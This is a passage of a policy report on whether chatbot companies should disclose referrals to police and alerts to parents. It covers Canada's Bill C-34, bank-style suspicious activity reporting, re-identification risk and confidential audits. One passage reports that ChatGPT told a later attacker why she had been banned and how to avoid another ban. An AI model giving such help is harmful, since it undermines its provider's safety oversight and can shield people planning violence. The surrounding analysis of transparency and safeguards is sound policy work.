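Article 15, which sets out what companies must include in their transparency reports, does not list Article 18 notices. It does require indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation tools. For a chatbot, that could include the tools that flag violence. But the figure would probably measure how often a tool correctly identified a breach of the company's rules, and a user can break those rules without being dangerous.

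### Canada

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) urged immediate action to bring chatbots into Canada's planned online harms law. The government then introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. At that point, there was still no public result from Ottawa's request that OpenAI re-examine its old flags.

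Under the bill, each operator would have to disclose its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the RCMP or another police force, along with the number of notifications and their circumstances, according to Geist (2026) in *Everything All At Once*, a detailed review by a Canadian law professor. These disclosures would appear in a digital safety plan, which the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes as a published transparency report. The bill would not require companies to report anyone to police, but a review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

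Separately, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. As under SB 243, this requirement does not involve escalation to parents, emergency services or police.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers any publicly available chatbot "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Geist notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet that test, so the bill could produce the first comparable counts from different companies.

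Those counts may be narrower than the government's description of the bill suggests. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) says that companies would have to be open about their reporting thresholds when a user intends to harm "themselves or another person". But the clause on police, as quoted in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, concerns a risk of death or serious bodily harm "to another individual". The counts might therefore leave out welfare checks on suicidal users and alerts to parents.

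A company could also report a low number because it wasn't looking for harmful content. Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16* quotes a clause that doesn't require operators to "proactively search" for such content. The clause protects privacy, but it means readers would need to know how much each company monitors before comparing referral numbers.

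Much else depends on regulations that nobody has written yet, including how often companies must report and how many users a service needs before the law applies to it, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*. The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its implications for constitutional rights. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* reports that the new regulator would take about 18 months to set up. Even if the bill passed at the start of 2027, the regulator would not be ready until about mid-2028.

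### The case for publishing more

The main argument for compulsory figures is that companies can't be trusted to judge themselves. When Ottawa introduced the bill, Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said that "self-regulation by platforms is not keeping people safe" (Karadeglija and Lee, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that by September her office had gone beyond transparency and asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence.

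A company might prefer silence because reporting disturbing conversations "forces them to share information" about how the product may be making threats worse, according to Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team. He was speaking to the New York Times, as quoted by SFist (2026), about reports to police, but published figures could embarrass a company in the same way. OpenAI's referrals have increased greatly since he worked there, so his account of its reluctance may be out of date.

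Advocates for young people want evidence about outcomes. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, argued that counts of sessions, messages and moderation flags show little about whether a chatbot helped a teenager. She called for independent studies by academics with access to company data. Tom Siegel, who directs the institute that tested ChatGPT's parental alerts, also hopes that OpenAI will share data with outside researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times. With access, researchers could look for missed cases and false alarms, which a total doesn't show.

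A legal requirement could also make companies count the same way. For example, a regulator could require all of them to count the people they report rather than the warnings they send.

Geist opposes, on privacy grounds, making companies report private conversations to police, because he thinks it would encourage them to monitor their users more. He prefers to make them disclose the policies they already have, so that users could decide what to confide. A referral figure would also help users decide. OpenAI's rate of one referral per 4.5 million weekly users in a quarter may reassure someone who has asked a single odd question, but the risk must be much higher for someone who writes about violence every day.

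### Could figures identify people?

A small number in a detailed table can identify one person. If OpenAI reported a single referral in a small country, and a local newspaper had written about one arrest, readers could easily connect the two. The table might then reveal that the person was a teenager, or that the danger involved a former partner.

Publishers of official statistics routinely deal with this problem by replacing small numbers with ranges such as "fewer than 10", but an exact total can still reveal a hidden number. Suppose OpenAI publishes an exact worldwide total of 200 and exact figures for nine countries that add up to 197. If the table has only one other country, anyone can subtract and find that it had three referrals. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to hide a second country's figure or round the total.

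Ranges can also hide too much. A band of 0 to 249, like the one used to report national security demands, would have concealed OpenAI's entire rise from a few referrals a quarter to just over 200. Bands of ten would protect most individuals and still show the trend. Combining small countries into regions would also help.

Publishing a figure during an investigation could warn a suspect or affect a trial. Waiting a year would probably avoid this, but the public would also learn about a badly chosen threshold a year late. A company could publish worldwide totals promptly and delay the breakdown by country.

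### Could figures help people avoid detection?

Knowing which words trigger a flag could help someone planning an attack avoid detection. This worry is realistic because, according to Mother Jones, the Tumbler Ridge attacker got an explanation from ChatGPT of why OpenAI had banned her and how to avoid another ban. Futurism warns that "swatters" could impersonate someone and type violent threats so that police raid that person's home. Knowing exactly what triggers a referral would help them too.

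This is a good objection to publishing the full criteria, but it hardly applies to results. Knowing that police found cause for concern in 40% of referrals would not help anyone get past a classifier. Even a figure for missed cases would be little help unless the company also described the conversations it missed.

The objection is stronger against Bill C-34, which would require companies to disclose their criteria, but how much stronger depends on the level of detail required. OpenAI has already told the Canadian government, in a public letter, that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. The letter describes the kind of conversation that may lead to a referral without listing any words or scores. A regulator could accept a similar description in the public plan and examine the detailed rules in private.

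### Would a count encourage more reports?

Critics of the Canadian bill think disclosure would change what companies do. The Epoch Times article, on the website of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, calls the clause on police "reasonable on the surface" but predicts that companies will take it as encouragement to pass sensitive chats to police. Police might then see private communications that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

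Geist also wants to protect users from surveillance, but he supports the clause. The two disagree about how companies would react. The bill would let a company state that it has no process for notifying police, but few would want to say so publicly after Tumbler Ridge. Some would probably adopt a process because they had to describe one. But OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before the government introduced the bill. Public anger and 41 lawsuits may push companies towards more referrals whether or not they have to report the number.

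The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the statement tabled in October, lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill engages. A company that voluntarily discloses a conversation is in a different position from one that does so because the state told it to, and pressure from a regulator could make it harder to tell whether a disclosure was voluntary.

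Publishing only a total could encourage a company to make more referrals or fewer. A company with few referrals looks negligent after an attack, and one with many looks like an informer after a mistaken police raid. Either company can improve its image by changing the number without making better decisions. The remedy is to publish evidence of unjustified referrals and missed cases beside the total. A company that doubled its referrals by sending weaker cases would then have to show that police found a smaller share of them justified, and one that cut its referrals would have to show how many more cases its reviewers missed.

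### Reporting users the way banks report customers

Marple also told the Times that police, not OpenAI's staff, should judge whether a threat is credible, and that AI companies should probably file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do. He now runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI.

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect crimes such as money laundering above a certain sum. They usually have 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. The law protects them from lawsuits over what they report. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which keeps them in a database for investigators and publishes counts by type of activity and institution.

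If every company sent the same form to the same office, that office could publish the totals itself and record what investigators found. Neither is possible while one company calls the FBI and another calls a city's police.

Banks' experience suggests that the number of reports could become enormous. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if the government fines banks for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they report cases they don't find very suspicious. Investigators then struggle to pick out the serious cases, so more reports can give them less information.

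The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that tracked law enforcement's responses, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had a reason to publicise a low figure.

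The 4% also understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72% said they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

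Civil liberties groups would worry about a searchable archive of chatbot escalations for the same reason it would be useful, which is that police could look up past reports. An old record of a bank transfer may help to solve a fraud years later. But almost all the records in an archive of violent thoughts would be about people who never hurt anyone, and an officer might look those people up after a neighbour's complaint or a traffic stop.

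In the earlier hypothetical example, human review cut 100,090 flags to 1,081 referrals. If the company feared penalties for not reporting and sent every flag to the government, investigators would hear about nine more people planning violence and 99,000 more harmless people. They might well find fewer of the people planning violence, because they would have so many more reports to sort through.

OpenAI has stated a similar worry. According to SFist, the company doesn't want to escalate needlessly when people are fantasising or talking as they would to a therapist. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them. His comparison supports a duty to report when the provider is fairly sure, but gives much less support to reporting on mere suspicion, as banks do.

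If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, Congress might also have to change it before companies could report on suspicion. A 30-day deadline would not help when someone plans to act the next day. The most promising part of Marple's idea is the single office with a standard form. Companies could use it for cases that human reviewers had already judged serious, and telephone the local police when time was short.

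Even with a central office, statistics on outcomes can be poor. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the attorney general to report every year on how the banks' reports are used, including the arrests and convictions they contribute to. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), the GAO concluded that the Department of Justice still needed to improve those statistics. A law applying the banking model to chatbots would need to require investigators to record their findings from the start.

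### Who should report what happened

A provider can fairly object that it isn't the right body to publish outcomes, because police may not tell it what they found and a family has every right to keep a child's crisis private. Someone else should then publish them.

In Canada, the RCMP could count the notifications it receives from each company and record what its officers found when they responded. The bill already requires companies to count the notifications they send, so a large difference between the two totals would indicate duplicate reports, lost reports or different definitions. The American attorney general could list chatbot companies separately from other providers in the annual report to Congress, and publish the report. Neither change would require companies to disclose any conversations.

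A police force may overstate the value of weak referrals if it wants more of them, or understate their value if it has too few officers. A short list of facts, such as whether officers found a weapon, leaves less room for this bias than an overall judgment of whether the referral was useful.

No public body receives parental alerts, so reports from recipients would have to come from a voluntary survey. Adam's Law offers a partial substitute by requiring California's attorney general to set up a channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots by January 2028. Parents could use it to report an alert that never came or one that was plainly wrong. Complaints wouldn't yield an error rate, because satisfied parents rarely complain and some parents never learn that an alert was missing. But a cluster of similar complaints could reveal a fault.

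### Confidential audits

An auditor can examine material that would be unsafe to publish, including the conversations, the reviewers' notes and the exact criteria. Auditing addresses the objections about identification and evasion better than publishing ranges or delaying publication. It could also show why a reviewer decided against an alert, which totals cannot show.

Under Adam's Law, operators must have an independent audit by January 2029 or before they first release a chatbot, whichever is later, and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

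The public may learn very little from the audit. The auditor must determine whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and describe how it tested its safeguards. A company could pass by following a policy that sends alerts to the wrong parents half the time. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, although it can't make the payment depend on the result.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general publish an annual report and set up a process for qualified researchers to use anonymised, aggregated audit data. The enacted law includes neither provision. The legislature said the audits were confidential to protect companies' proprietary information, and did not mention children's privacy. Aggregated error rates would reveal little about either a child or a trade secret, so that reasoning doesn't explain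 why the provision for researchers was dropped.

Companies also complained about the cost. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said the duties would weigh too heavily on start-ups. On audits, the exemption until 2032 largely answers the second complaint. For a company the size of OpenAI, an auditor could re-read every referral from a quarter in little time. Re-reading a sample of the cases the company didn't refer would take longer, but only its own records can show how many of those it should have referred.

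An audit can protect users' privacy and still produce public numbers. The auditor could read the conversations in private, then publish how many cases it sampled, how many decisions it disagreed with in each direction, and how often two auditors agreed. Adam's Law permits such a summary, but a company could also comply by publishing reassuring text without any figures.
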